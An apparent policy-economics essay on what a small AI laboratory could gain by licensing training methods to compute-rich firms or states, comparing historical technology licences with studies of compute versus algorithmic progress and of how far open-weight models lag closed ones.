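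Japan also had to pay for much more than the licences. IBM rented out its computers, so its competitors needed enough money to build machines and then wait years for the income. The government and seven manufacturers set up a joint rental company with loans from public funds, banks and insurers, as IPSJ Computer Museum's *Establishment of Japan Electronic Computer Company (JECC)* describes. MITI also financed joint research.

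China had a larger market to offer but at first got less for it. Its first two car joint ventures, with American Motors in 1983 and Volkswagen in 1984, mostly assembled cars from imported kits containing every part, which let foreign companies sell outdated models without paying import duties of around 250%. *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading* (Bai, Barwick and colleagues, 2024) attributes the poor results to weak competition, which gave the companies little reason to bring their best models, and to the lack of any rule requiring them to transfer technology.

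In 1994 the Chinese government banned kit assembly, required joint ventures to set up research centres, encouraged the use of local parts and capped foreign ownership at 50%. The Chinese partners were all state-owned, so the government also had a say in the ventures' main decisions. The cap was a compromise, because a foreign company with a small stake might have kept its newer technology at home. The foreign share had been 40% or less in three of the first four ventures, but after 1994 it was almost always 50%. China lifted the cap in 2022.

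*Quid Pro Quo* (Holmes, McGrattan and Prescott, 2015) estimates what this kind of exchange was worth to each side. It models several economies in which companies invest in know-how that they can use in many countries at once, and in which China demands a share of that know-how in return for entry to its market. It bases its assumptions about the deals on Chinese patent records. An earlier version of the paper reported large welfare gains for China and losses for the countries that invested there, and the model fitted the data significantly better with the policy included. These results come from a simulation and depend on how much know-how the model assumes foreign companies handed over.

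A state that succeeds at this kind of bargaining can reduce the amount of technology there is to bargain for. Prescott's policy paper *The Costs of Quid Pro Quo* (2015) warned of long-term harm to technology investment worldwide. A company that expects to surrender part of its know-how in its largest market has less reason to develop more. Very tough terms could therefore be a mistake for a state that wants a licence to future versions as well as the present one.

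### What the joint ventures passed on

The car study by Bai and colleagues is the most detailed evidence on how much a local partner learns. It uses surveys of Chinese car owners that the market research firm J.D. Power ran from 2001 to 2014, covering models that made up over 90% of sales. Owners reported defects from the first months of ownership and rated qualities such as fuel economy and handling. The table gives the average number of defects per 100 vehicles.

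| Maker | 2001–2003 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint ventures | 276 | 95 |
| Chinese partners' own models | 485 | 123 |
| Chinese companies without a foreign partner | 348 | 133 |

The partners cut their defects by 362, compared with 215 for the companies without a foreign partner. The joint ventures may not explain all of the difference of 147, about two-fifths of the partners' improvement, because the partners started from a worse position and may have improved for other reasons. Bai and colleagues therefore looked at each model's relative strengths. BMW's joint venture, for example, makes cars with strong engines, and Toyota's makes cars that use little fuel. If technology passes through ownership ties, BMW's partner should be relatively good at engines, and Toyota's at fuel economy.

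Bai and colleagues found this pattern, but it was weak. When a joint venture's model scored one standard deviation higher on some quality, its partner's own models in the same class scored about 0.1 standard deviations higher on it than other Chinese models did. They estimated that ownership ties accounted for 8.3% of the partners' quality improvement, relative to companies without such ties. This estimate excludes whatever the whole industry learnt from foreign carmakers, and any savings in production costs. The pattern also took a long time to appear, with no clear effect in ventures less than ten years old.

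Some licensees have also learnt less because they had a foreign partner. Howell (2018), in *Joint ventures and technology adoption*, studied how Chinese carmakers responded when the government tightened fuel-economy standards, which they could meet by improving their technology or by making lower-quality cars. Carmakers with joint ventures lowered their quality and prices relative to those without. Howell argues that a company earning money from a foreign partner's cars has less reason to develop cars that would compete with them. BYD and Geely, now two of China's best-known carmakers, had no joint venture with a foreign carmaker in Bai's data.

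Across Chinese industry as a whole, the results are more favourable. Jiang, Keller and colleagues (2018), in *International Joint Ventures and Internal Technology Transfer vs. External Technology Spillovers*, found that other companies in the same industry gained from joint ventures, and that the gains grew after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. In the paper's original version, *International Joint Ventures and Internal versus External Technology Transfer*, companies that did a lot of research benefited most. These findings are compatible with the two car studies if a licence mainly helps companies already trying to develop the technology themselves. In that case, a licensee's own research makes the licence more valuable in the short term, but also gives the licensee better alternatives at the next renewal.

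### Rival licensors

In the mid-1970s, Taiwan's government set out to acquire a complete chip-making process and gave the job to the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), a semi-official laboratory founded in 1973. Local companies mostly did assembly work and were too small to buy the technology themselves. Some officials and engineers objected that the state should create good conditions for innovation and leave manufacturing to others, according to Taiwan Insight's *A Short History of Semiconductor Technology in Taiwan* (2024). ITRI went ahead and insisted on learning the whole manufacturing process, with a demonstration factory that could sell chips abroad.

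Robert Tsao, who worked on the project and later ran the chip company UMC, recalled in Computer History Museum's *Taiwanese IT Pioneers* (2011) that ITRI had 14 candidate sellers to choose from. ITRI chose the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) because it was the most advanced in CMOS, a type of chip that uses little power and suited the digital watches that Taiwan planned to make. They signed a licence on 5 March 1976, and the following month ITRI sent 19 engineers to RCA for training. The four-year project had a budget of $10 million, according to IT History Society's *Chintay Shih*, a profile of one of its leaders.

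There were 13 other candidates for the contract, so RCA could not have kept Taiwan out of chip-making by refusing, and it had good reason to take the fee and teach thoroughly. ITRI was also an unusually well-informed buyer. Its advisers were engineers of Chinese and Taiwanese origin working in America, whose expertise reduced Arrow's problem that buyers cannot judge knowledge before they have it. However, the chief adviser, Pan Wen-yuan, who had organised the group, worked at the research laboratory of RCA, which won the contract.

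ITRI took about three years to absorb the process and another three to transfer it to UMC, a new private company. By then leading American and Japanese companies were making much finer circuits, so UMC was not a serious competitor to them at first. RCA had no lasting leverage over Taiwan's industry. General Electric bought RCA in 1986, and at the end of that year TSMC, which ITRI's researchers went on to build, signed a technology agreement with Philips.

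Competition among sellers can also hurt their home country. Choi, Cui and colleagues (2025) found that joint ventures between American and Chinese companies benefited large American companies at the expense of smaller ones and of American workers' real wages. They estimate that banning such ventures from 1999 would have raised American welfare by 1.2%. The two laboratories in the earlier example faced the same problem, since each gained by licensing but both lost when both did it. The estimate depends heavily on the model behind it, but it helps explain why a licensor's government may step in even when the licensor is content with the deal.

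### The speed of further innovation

Samsung bought the design of its first 64-kilobit memory chip from Micron for "a few million dollars", according to *FAB / VOL. II*, an online history of the chip industry. It estimates that when Samsung produced its first working samples of each generation, it was behind the industry leader by about four years in December 1983, three in October 1984, two in July 1986 and one in February 1988. The price and the lags come from this one popular account and are only rough guides, but later events are better established. In 1992 Samsung was the first company to develop a 64-megabit chip, according to Fox Business' *How Samsung Got Into the Chip Business*. Thirty years later it had 43.5% of the world market for this kind of memory and another Korean company, SK Hynix, had 27.4%, according to Asia Business Daily's *History of D-RAM, the Hero of Korea's Semiconductor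 Miracle*. Both overtook Micron, which is still in business.

Memory chips quadruple in capacity about every three years, and each generation sells for only five or six years, according to ETRI, a Korean state research institute. A single design therefore lost its value quickly. If Samsung had only been able to copy, it would have had to return to Micron or another supplier for the next design, and the licensor would have had strong leverage. Samsung instead developed later generations itself, which was very expensive because prices collapsed as it began. *FAB / VOL. II* describes how the price of a 64-kilobit chip fell from $3.50 to $0.35 and how losses reached more than $300 million by the end of 1986, which the parent group absorbed.

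Micron, a small licensor, had taught Samsung, a rich licensee that could pay for years of its own research. Micron's fee appears to have been modest and fixed, so Micron would have gained nothing from Samsung's later growth. IBM charged a 5% royalty that covered future patents, and its payments rose with its licensees' sales. A royalty of this kind gives the licensor a share of V as it grows, at least until the contract ends.

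Philips remained a licensor to TSMC for longer. Their agreement of December 1986 covered technology and patents for an initial term of ten years. It also gave TSMC sublicences under patents of other companies with which Philips had agreements. When the initial term ended, the two companies amended parts of the agreement and continued. The preamble to the amended version, which TSMC disclosed as *Technology Co-operation Agreement*, described the original as still providing a valued framework. A young chip maker could learn a process and then improve it, but it would still need rights to other companies' patents. Philips's large collection of patents and cross-licences was therefore probably the hardest part to replace, much like the catalyst in Teece's petrochemical example. Philips was also a founding shareholder in TSMC, so the contract's survival does not show how much bargaining power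 the licence alone gave it.

### Cash and control

The biotechnology industry has enough licences to study statistically. A small company with a promising drug often signs an alliance with a large one that can pay for trials and sales. *The Control of Technology Alliances* (Lerner and Merges, 1998) examines who received the right to make decisions in such alliances, using 200 contracts and a close study of three companies. According to The Business of Biotechnology, an industry website, the paper identified as many as 25 such rights, including the right to stop clinical trials, ownership of the core technology and of technology developed from it, and a casting vote on the alliance's committee.

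The study tested a theory by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, which holds that the parties give control to whichever side would use it to create the most value, provided that the research company has enough money. If it does not, the partner that pays may demand control even where the research company would have used it better. As the theory predicts, research companies with more money kept more of the rights. The evidence was ambiguous on whether companies with later-stage projects, such as drugs that had already done well in trials, got better terms.

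For a laboratory that wants influence over how a compute owner uses its methods, the result suggests that cash may protect control better than mature technology does. The laboratory should therefore raise money before it negotiates, and sign when it can afford to walk away. The study shows only a correlation, though. Investors give more money to companies with better science, and those companies might have kept more control anyway.

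### How quickly secrets leak

A company loses less by going without a licence if it can imitate the technology cheaply and quickly. The economist Edwin Mansfield and his colleagues collected data on 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery companies in the northeastern United States. Imitators had already appeared for 34 of the products, and for the other 14 the researchers used the innovators' estimates. In *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, Mansfield reported that, on average, imitation cost about 65% as much as the original innovation and took about 70% as long.

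Suppose a laboratory spent $20 million and 12 months on a method that is worth $3 million a month to a company with a lot of compute. At Mansfield's averages, the company could match it for $13 million in 8.4 months, so it should pay no more for a licence than $13 million + 8.4 × $3 million = $38.2 million. If more compute let the company run its experiments in parallel and finish in four months at the same cost, the limit would fall to $25 million. If the company also used the method more, making it worth $6 million a month, the limit would be $37 million. A licensee's growth can therefore raise or lower the price, as in the bargaining examples.

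Imitation costs varied widely around these averages. For about half the products, the imitator's cost was either below 40% of the innovator's or above 90%. For about a seventh, it was at least as high as the innovator's, often because of unpatented know-how that rivals could not easily get for some time. Small laboratories would need such know-how to keep their bargaining power through several contracts.

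Patents gave limited protection. Competitors imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years. Companies estimated that a patent typically raised the cost of imitation by 11%. The increase was about 30% for prescription drugs and 7% for electronics and machinery. For two unpatented products, a patent would have made imitation cheaper by revealing what the company was keeping secret.

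In another study, Mansfield surveyed 100 American companies and found that rivals generally knew about a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and knew how the finished product or process worked within about a year. Part of this leakage happens in conversation. Von Hippel (1988), in *The Sources of Innovation*, points out that engineers who need unpublished know-how often have to ask another specialist, and that the specialists most likely to have it work for competitors. Know-how also spreads when employees change jobs. Among 4,099 people in the Chinese car industry who changed employers, Bai and colleagues counted 617 who moved from a joint venture to a domestic company, and found that such moves strengthened the transfer of quality.

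A company can know how a technique works and still be unable to use it. Mansfield found that it generally took more than ten years for all the major companies in American coal, steel, railways and brewing to begin using an important new technique. Companies and countries that spent more on research were quicker to adopt what others had developed, so a leak is most useful to rivals that have their own researchers.

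### How far the comparison with AI holds

Every successful licensee in these cases could pay for the other things it needed. Taiwan built a factory with its licence, Samsung's parent covered its losses, and Japan financed the rental of its computers. A state that wants to license AI methods may be unable to do the same, because it lacks compute, which costs far more than the $10 million that Taiwan spent. Without compute, a licence to training methods would do little for it.

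Patents also matter less in AI. MITI got IBM to license patents, and Philips's patents probably helped it stay useful to TSMC. AI laboratories rely mainly on secrecy and staying ahead, which weakens the case that a small laboratory could repeat what Philips did.

The faster pace of AI could help such a laboratory. If a secret takes a year to leak but a better method replaces it after six months, the leak does little harm. Car licensors had no need to hurry because their partners took more than ten years to learn, but an AI licensor would have to keep producing improvements at least as fast as its licensee could find them, with far less compute for experiments. Mansfield's figures offer little guidance on this, because they are decades old and come from industries where an imitator could not speed up its research by running thousands of experiments on rented machines.

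Hosted access also differs from most of these licences because the supplier can cut off a customer overnight, whereas RCA could not take back what it had taught 19 engineers. The closest comparison is the car kits of the 1980s. A Chinese factory could assemble foreign cars for years without learning how to design one, and it could not keep producing without new shipments of kits. A government whose companies build applications on a foreign model may be in a similar position, with jobs and useful products but little knowledge of how to train a model. China responded by requiring foreign carmakers to set up research centres and use local parts. It could do this because they badly wanted access to its market, but few middle powers have a market that AI companies want as much.

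The historical record is also skewed towards success. Museums and business histories cover UMC and Samsung because they became large, and some of the evidence comes from people who ran the successful projects. Companies that bought a licence, failed to master the technology and closed left much less evidence. The Chinese car studies avoid some of this bias because they include ordinary companies. They found slow, modest learning, and Howell's found that companies with foreign partners performed worse. A state considering a strategy built on a licence should probably expect a result closer to those companies' than to Samsung's.

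## How much of a model's performance compute explains

A licence to training methods is worth most to a company that could not get the same result by buying more chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists three inputs to progress at the frontier: compute, algorithmic advances and data. A company with large clusters already has plenty of compute. If compute explains most of the best models' lead over the rest, the company has a good alternative to the licence and the licensor can charge little. But the company needs the people who know the methods if those explain most of the lead.

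Researchers often measure a method by the compute it replaces. A method that gets a given result from half the usual compute has a compute-equivalent gain of 2. A company about to spend $100 million on a training run could match that gain by spending $200 million instead, so it should pay at most $100 million for a licence to the method. During a chip shortage the company may be unable to buy the extra compute, and the most it should pay then depends on how much the better model would earn.

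### A comparison of 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the effect of compute from that of methods. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. They calculated training compute as c = 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights in the model and D the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in its training data. They then fitted the equation

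ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the test score after a correction for lucky guesses. The left-hand side is the log-odds of that score, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. δ has one value for each of three release periods and reflects what the whole field had learnt by then. ν has one value for each developer and reflects what that developer does better or worse than others. ε is the remainder, which is specific to each model.

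The estimate of β was 0.79, so ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.2. A model that scores 50% would reach about 69% with ten times the compute and 83% with a hundred times. Dividing any other term by β converts it into a number of tenfold increases in compute. For the last period δ was 0.69, so a developer in early 2023 needed about 7.5 times (10^(0.69/0.79)) as much compute as one in late 2024 to reach the same score.

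To see what improved frontier performance, Mertens and colleagues compared the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Llama 2 70B scored 30.2% and GPT-4.5 scored 84.6%.

| Source of the change | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 |
| Methods shared by the whole field | +0.7 |
| Difference between the two developers | +0.3 |
| Peculiarities of the two models | −1.3 |
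| Total (the parts do not add up exactly because of rounding) | +2.5 |

Compute grew about 5,000-fold between the two models, which alone would have raised the score by more than the observed increase. In a related calculation, compute accounted for 77% of the performance of Llama 2 70B and 88% of that of GPT-4.5. Mertens and colleagues summarise compute's share as 80–90% at the frontier.

The third row matters most to a licensor, because a secret method would show up there. Developers could use the shared methods without paying each other, although a licence might have given some of them a method sooner. The difference between OpenAI and Meta was equivalent to slightly more than doubling the compute, which is small compared with a 5,000-fold increase.

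Methods mattered much more for small models. Among the major developers, the compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold over the period; including smaller developers, it fell about 8,000-fold. Shared methods and developers' own methods contributed about equally to the 50-fold reduction. DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of each unit of compute as small developers did, and the most efficient companies, Microsoft and Nvidia, got about 60 times as much.

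Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to keep a lead at the frontier without better access to compute. A laboratory without compute may therefore do better licensing methods that make models smaller and cheaper to run. Large companies also want such methods, because they pay for compute every time a user asks a question. But licensing them is more likely to bring income than influence over the most capable systems.

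### Weak points in the estimate

The 80–90% figure is somewhat uncertain because Mertens and colleagues relied on outside estimates of training compute for 16 models, including important frontier ones. OpenAI and other closed developers do not publish theirs. When these models were left out, the best model of the last period was DeepSeek V3, and compute contributed 1.5 to the change in log-odds, against 0.7 for shared methods. Compute was still the largest factor, but by about two to one instead of four to one. The parts listed for this second comparison add up to much less than the stated total, so the exact split may be unreliable.

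The effect of compute also seems to be weaker among large models. In the half of the major developers' models that used the most compute, β was 0.47 instead of 0.79. With that β, the 5,000-fold increase would explain about 1.7 of the 2.5 points, or 70%, and shared methods would have the same effect as about a 51-fold increase in compute instead of a 7.5-fold one. This half has only 61 models, so the margins of error are wide. Still, a licensee with a lot of compute would build large models, and methods may matter more for those than the headline estimate suggests.

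The regression also provides little information about the developers a licensee would most like to learn from. OpenAI's estimated advantage over small developers was about tenfold, but the margin of error was so large that it could have no advantage at all. Anthropic's estimate was similar. Mertens and colleagues had few models from either company, and all their compute figures were uncertain.

Even a precisely estimated developer effect would combine methods with data, engineering and distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. A regression that counts only the student's compute would overstate its developer's efficiency, because it leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation could explain part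 of the 60-fold advantage of Microsoft and Nvidia. If so, a licensee would need access to a strong teacher model as well as the recipe. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* raises a related problem for licensing, which is that some of a frontier company's innovations may work only with its particular combination of models, hardware and software.

Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis with MATH Level 5, a set of difficult mathematics problems. Compute's share at the frontier was about three-quarters, and shared methods were equivalent to 11 times the compute. Secret methods mattered somewhat more than in the main test. The data end in March 2025. The analysis left out ten reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because the researchers had no figures for the compute those models use while answering. With those models included, compute was still the largest factor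 at the frontier, but by a smaller margin.

### Methods that gain from scale

The calculation by Mertens and colleagues assumes that a better method is equivalent to multiplying compute by the same factor in small and large runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence against that assumption. An earlier estimate held that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. By removing well-known innovations from small models, they could account for a factor of about 8. Adding published estimates for other improvements brought the total to about 76, which left most of the 22,000 unexplained.

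They suspected that some methods help more in larger runs. To test this, they trained Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and LSTMs, an older type that reads text one token at a time. The models had between 1.6 million and 29 million weights, and both types learnt from the same text. For each type they fitted

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

where L is the loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token), C is the training compute, and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can remove. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times the compute therefore removes about 19% of the remaining loss in a Transformer but only 14% in an LSTM.

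The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute because the two curves have different slopes. At about 10^15 FLOP, the total gain over the LSTM was 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they took as the compute budget for 2023, the move from LSTMs to an early Transformer alone gave a 352-fold gain.

They found one other large improvement of this kind, Chinchilla scaling, which is a rule for dividing extra compute between a bigger model and more training text. The rule, named after a 2022 DeepMind model, was worth 3.7-fold at the 2023 budget. All the improvements that did not depend on scale came to 2.6-fold. The three figures multiply to about 3,360-fold, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that on a logarithmic scale.

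Gundlach and colleagues conclude that developers with large compute budgets gain more from a new algorithm than developers with small ones, so a license to the algorithm is worth more to them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a method has a compute-equivalent gain of 1.5 on a $10 million run and 3 on a $1 billion run. It replaces $5 million of extra compute for the small licensee and $2 billion for the large one. If a licensee's budget grows from $10 million to $1 billion during a contract, the license's value to it rises 400-fold while its budget rises 100-fold.

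But the method earns the larger sum only when it runs on a cluster that somebody else owns. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capabilities only while there is enough training compute to use them. In that case, if the licensee stopped adding compute, further improvements in the method would eventually be worth nothing to the licensee.

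A larger licensee is also more likely to discover the method on its own. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) points out that as the gain from a method grows, researchers need less skill to notice it. If nobody had invented the Transformer yet, even a badly built one would easily beat an LSTM at 2026 scale. So the licensee's alternative to a deal improves as the deal becomes more valuable.

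Both sides would also have to agree on what to compare the method with. Gundlach and colleagues study a series of Transformers that use a mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each token. The series' efficiency gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year as compute grows, but its gain over ordinary Transformers stays constant at 2x. A licensor would like to quote the first figure, but a licensee should pay only for the improvement over the best method it already has or can get free, which may be much smaller.

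### How well the scaling result holds up

The main weakness of the experiments is that Gundlach and colleagues trained models with far less compute than the ones they draw conclusions about. Epoch AI's newsletter article criticised the paper's first version for extrapolating about five orders of magnitude beyond its experiments. In a revision of November 2026, Gundlach and colleagues tested how much this matters. Changing the difference between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction, while keeping the measured result at 10^16 FLOP fixed, moved the total gain from 3,360 to as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. The direction of the effect seems fairly reliable, but its size is too uncertain for a licensor to base a price on.

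Mertens and colleagues tested whether methods had been making compute more productive at large scale, in which case β should have risen over time. Their estimate rose from 0.64 in the first period to about 0.80 in the last, but the margin of error was too wide to distinguish this from no change. This is consistent with the findings of Gundlach and colleagues, since the Transformer (2017) and Chinchilla (early 2022) both came before the first of the 809 models. It suggests that methods with a large effect on scaling are rare, and that a small laboratory cannot count on finding one in time for each renewal.

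Other researchers think that much of the progress usually credited to algorithms comes from better data. Beren Millidge argued this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), and Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) tested it. They trained small models on combinations of publicly known training recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, replacing the 2019 data with the 2025 data improved performance as much as using 12 times the compute, while replacing the recipe was equivalent to using 3.7 times the compute. The two gains were largely independent, so a developer could have had either without the other.

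Patel and Han caution against concluding that work on models mattered less. They think its main contribution was making very large training runs possible, by preventing failures that do not occur at small scale. They also expect careful selection of text to matter less for large models, which have room to learn from poorer material too. Forethought cites research that found filtering text could do harm once a run was big enough.

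A licensor's prospects thus depend on the kind of improvement it sells. The table gives compute-equivalent gains.

| Improvement | In a smaller run | In a larger run |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | About 8 at 10^15 FLOP, with minor changes included | About 350 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP (extrapolated) |
| Chinchilla scaling | About 1 at 10^20 FLOP | 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Mixture of experts | 2, on the assumption of Gundlach and colleagues | 7 at 10^22 FLOP and rising, on an estimate that Forethought cites |
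| Minor changes to the recipe | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Better selection of web text | 12 at 10^19 FLOP | Probably less, but Patel and Han did not measure it |

A laboratory that specialises in choosing training text could charge a small developer a good price for its work, but a large developer might hardly need it. A better architecture would be worth more to a large developer than to a small one, but the laboratory that has it may have trouble proving this, because the gain barely shows in the small training runs it can afford.

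### Inventing a method with little compute

A laboratory has to find a method before it can license it, and the experiments this takes also use compute. Barnett (2025) estimated how much in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He listed 36 innovations used by the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. For each one, he used the original paper to work out the total operations in its experiments and the combined speed of the hardware.

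The original Transformer experiments took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, which their inventors could check without training whole models. Some of the nine still needed many chips, including a way of splitting a model across a cluster that took hardware equivalent to about 480 Nvidia H100 chips.

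Barnett asked whether governments could slow AI progress by capping compute. A cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, and so would a cap equal to the number of operations used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. He concluded that such caps would not slow algorithmic progress dramatically and that American controls on chip exports were unlikely to slow it in rival states. The same result means that a party with little compute would have had enough to run the experiments behind about half of these innovations.

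The half of the innovations that it would have had enough compute to develop are mostly the older ones. All eight innovations from 2024 took more operations than GPT-2's training, and seven took over 30 times as many. The catalogue has no hardware figures for those eight, so the result for eight H100s comes entirely from earlier years. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which saves memory when a model is running, took about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Eight H100s would need more than seven months for that at full rated speed, and real training runs are slower.

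Barnett found that the operations used to develop a new innovation grew 2.5-fold a year and the hardware 2.1-fold. If this growth continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP. That is out of reach for many university groups, but it is between a tenth and a hundredth of what the largest developers used to train a frontier model in 2025, and a determined middle power could probably pay for it. A state might therefore gain more leverage from a research cluster than from a share of a frontier training run.

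These figures omit much of the compute used to develop the innovations. Barnett counted only the experiments reported in the original papers, so he missed failed attempts and much of the later work of testing whether a method still helps at large scale. The figures also exclude methods that closed developers kept secret. On the other hand, he thinks researchers with less compute would have used it more carefully, so the innovations might have needed less. Having enough compute to run an experiment is also only part of inventing something. Universities produced seven of the 36 innovations and companies the other 29, though Barnett warns that developers tend to cite their own work, which may account for some of that imbalance.

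He also counts each innovation once, regardless of how large a gain it produced. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the improvements that do not depend on scale gave less than a 1.5-fold gain, while two changes, the Transformer and Chinchilla, accounted for nearly all the progress. Developing the Transformer took 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which is within reach of almost any laboratory. The Chinchilla experiments took about 10^23 FLOP, over 2,500 times as much, because the researchers had to train many models to see how the best balance between model size and training data shifts with scale. A group with little compute could have invented the Transformer but had little chance of discovering the Chinchilla result.

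The Transformer also shows how hard it is to price such a method early. Its advantage was visible in small experiments, but most of its value came years later, in other companies' much larger runs. A small laboratory that licensed it out in 2017 would have needed a royalty like IBM's to share in that value.

Compute shortages may also steer research towards methods that compute owners do not need. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that past methods favoured large runs partly because developers were scaling up, and that researchers with a fixed amount of compute might get better at small runs. Barnett expects a similar shift under strict caps. These methods would be valuable to other states and small firms, which could share or trade them among themselves, but would give them little leverage over a frontier developer.

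### Reinforcement learning

None of the three studies covers reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the recent progress. In this method, a model attempts many tasks, such as mathematics problems, and training strengthens the behaviour that led to correct answers. Developers usually apply it after pretraining. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that moving from conventional to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, although reasoning models cost more to run. That is more than the 7.5-fold gain that Mertens and colleagues attribute to all shared methods over about two years. Epoch AI also observes that capabilities improved over a recent year in which training compute grew little, which is hard to explain if compute drives nearly all progress.

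A laboratory that cannot afford pretraining could start from somebody else's open-weight model and spend its whole budget on reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used 100,000 chip-hours to train R1-Zero with reinforcement learning, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). That was 3.75% of the chip time it had used for pretraining and would take 1,000 chips about four days.

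But the same paper found that a method that does better on a small budget can do worse on a large one, since each method levels off at its own ceiling. According to the paper, most academics have been shut out of this work because there is no reliable way to pick methods in advance. As a partial remedy, it proposes fitting a curve to the early part of training and using it to predict the rest. In a run of 100,000 chip-hours, the prediction closely matched the result. If this works for other methods, a small laboratory could show a buyer a credible forecast without paying for the full run, which would make it easier for buyers to judge a method before they have it.

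The gains from reinforcement learning also seem to depend on how good the model was beforehand. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to small models with different amounts of pretraining, and the better-pretrained models reached higher performance ceilings. The best share of total compute to spend on reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million weights to about 28% for one with 680 million. If the pattern holds for models thousands of times larger, a good reinforcement-learning method is worth more to a company that has already paid for extensive pretraining, so the licensor again gains from its licensee's compute.

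Forethought also thinks these methods probably gain from scale but found no conclusive evidence. Testing this would be difficult, because the result depends on every earlier stage of training and researchers have no agreed way to measure how well a model handles tasks unlike those it practised on. A licensor and licensee negotiating today would have to guess how much a method will add in the licensee's largest run. They could tie part of the fee to the measured result, but the licensee would run the test and have a reason to report a low figure.

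## How long followers take to catch up

A licence to a secret method is worth about as much as the head start it gives, so its price depends on how long competitors take to catch up. That delay also matters to customers of hosted models, because an open-weight model may soon do the work they now pay a closed developer for.

### Measured lags

Epoch AI compares models on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. In October 2025 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by three months on average since January 2023. In May 2026 it found a lag of four months for the year so far. The average gap was 8 ECI points, about the difference between the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

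For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open model and looked for the last date on which no closed model was significantly better. The test is lenient because Epoch resampled its benchmark scores many times and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. Requiring the open model's own score to be higher raised the average lag to six months. The change from three months to four is smaller than this difference between definitions, so it is weak evidence of a trend.

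Other figures also suggest that four months is a low estimate. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points equal about seven months of progress. The best open model in Epoch's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, scored 151.6 in April 2026, five months after Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5.

In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported that open models lagged the frontier in hacking skills by four to seven months. That was down from the six to ten months AISI had found for open models from the first nine months of 2025. One test consisted of 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. Another was a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

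The leading open model in these tests was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged its overall capabilities similar to those of a closed model from December 2025. A personal web page, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), also assessed it, using an index compiled by the company Artificial Analysis. The model's lag ranged from about three to seven months.

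| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI's overall assessment | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI's simulated network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

Later readings are at the upper end of this range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities for GLM-5.3, the next version, in October 2026, and a lag of about seven months in September on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. The cyber gap may therefore have stopped narrowing, although Epoch and AISI use different tests. AISI had warned that its July result did not predict whether open models would match the large jumps that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April.

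The lag between Chinese and American models seems similar to the lag between open and closed models, partly because Chinese companies make many of the best open models. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by 7 months on average. The gap has ranged from 4 to 14 months, so a buyer who counts on the average could wait twice as long as expected.

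### Benchmarks and practical use

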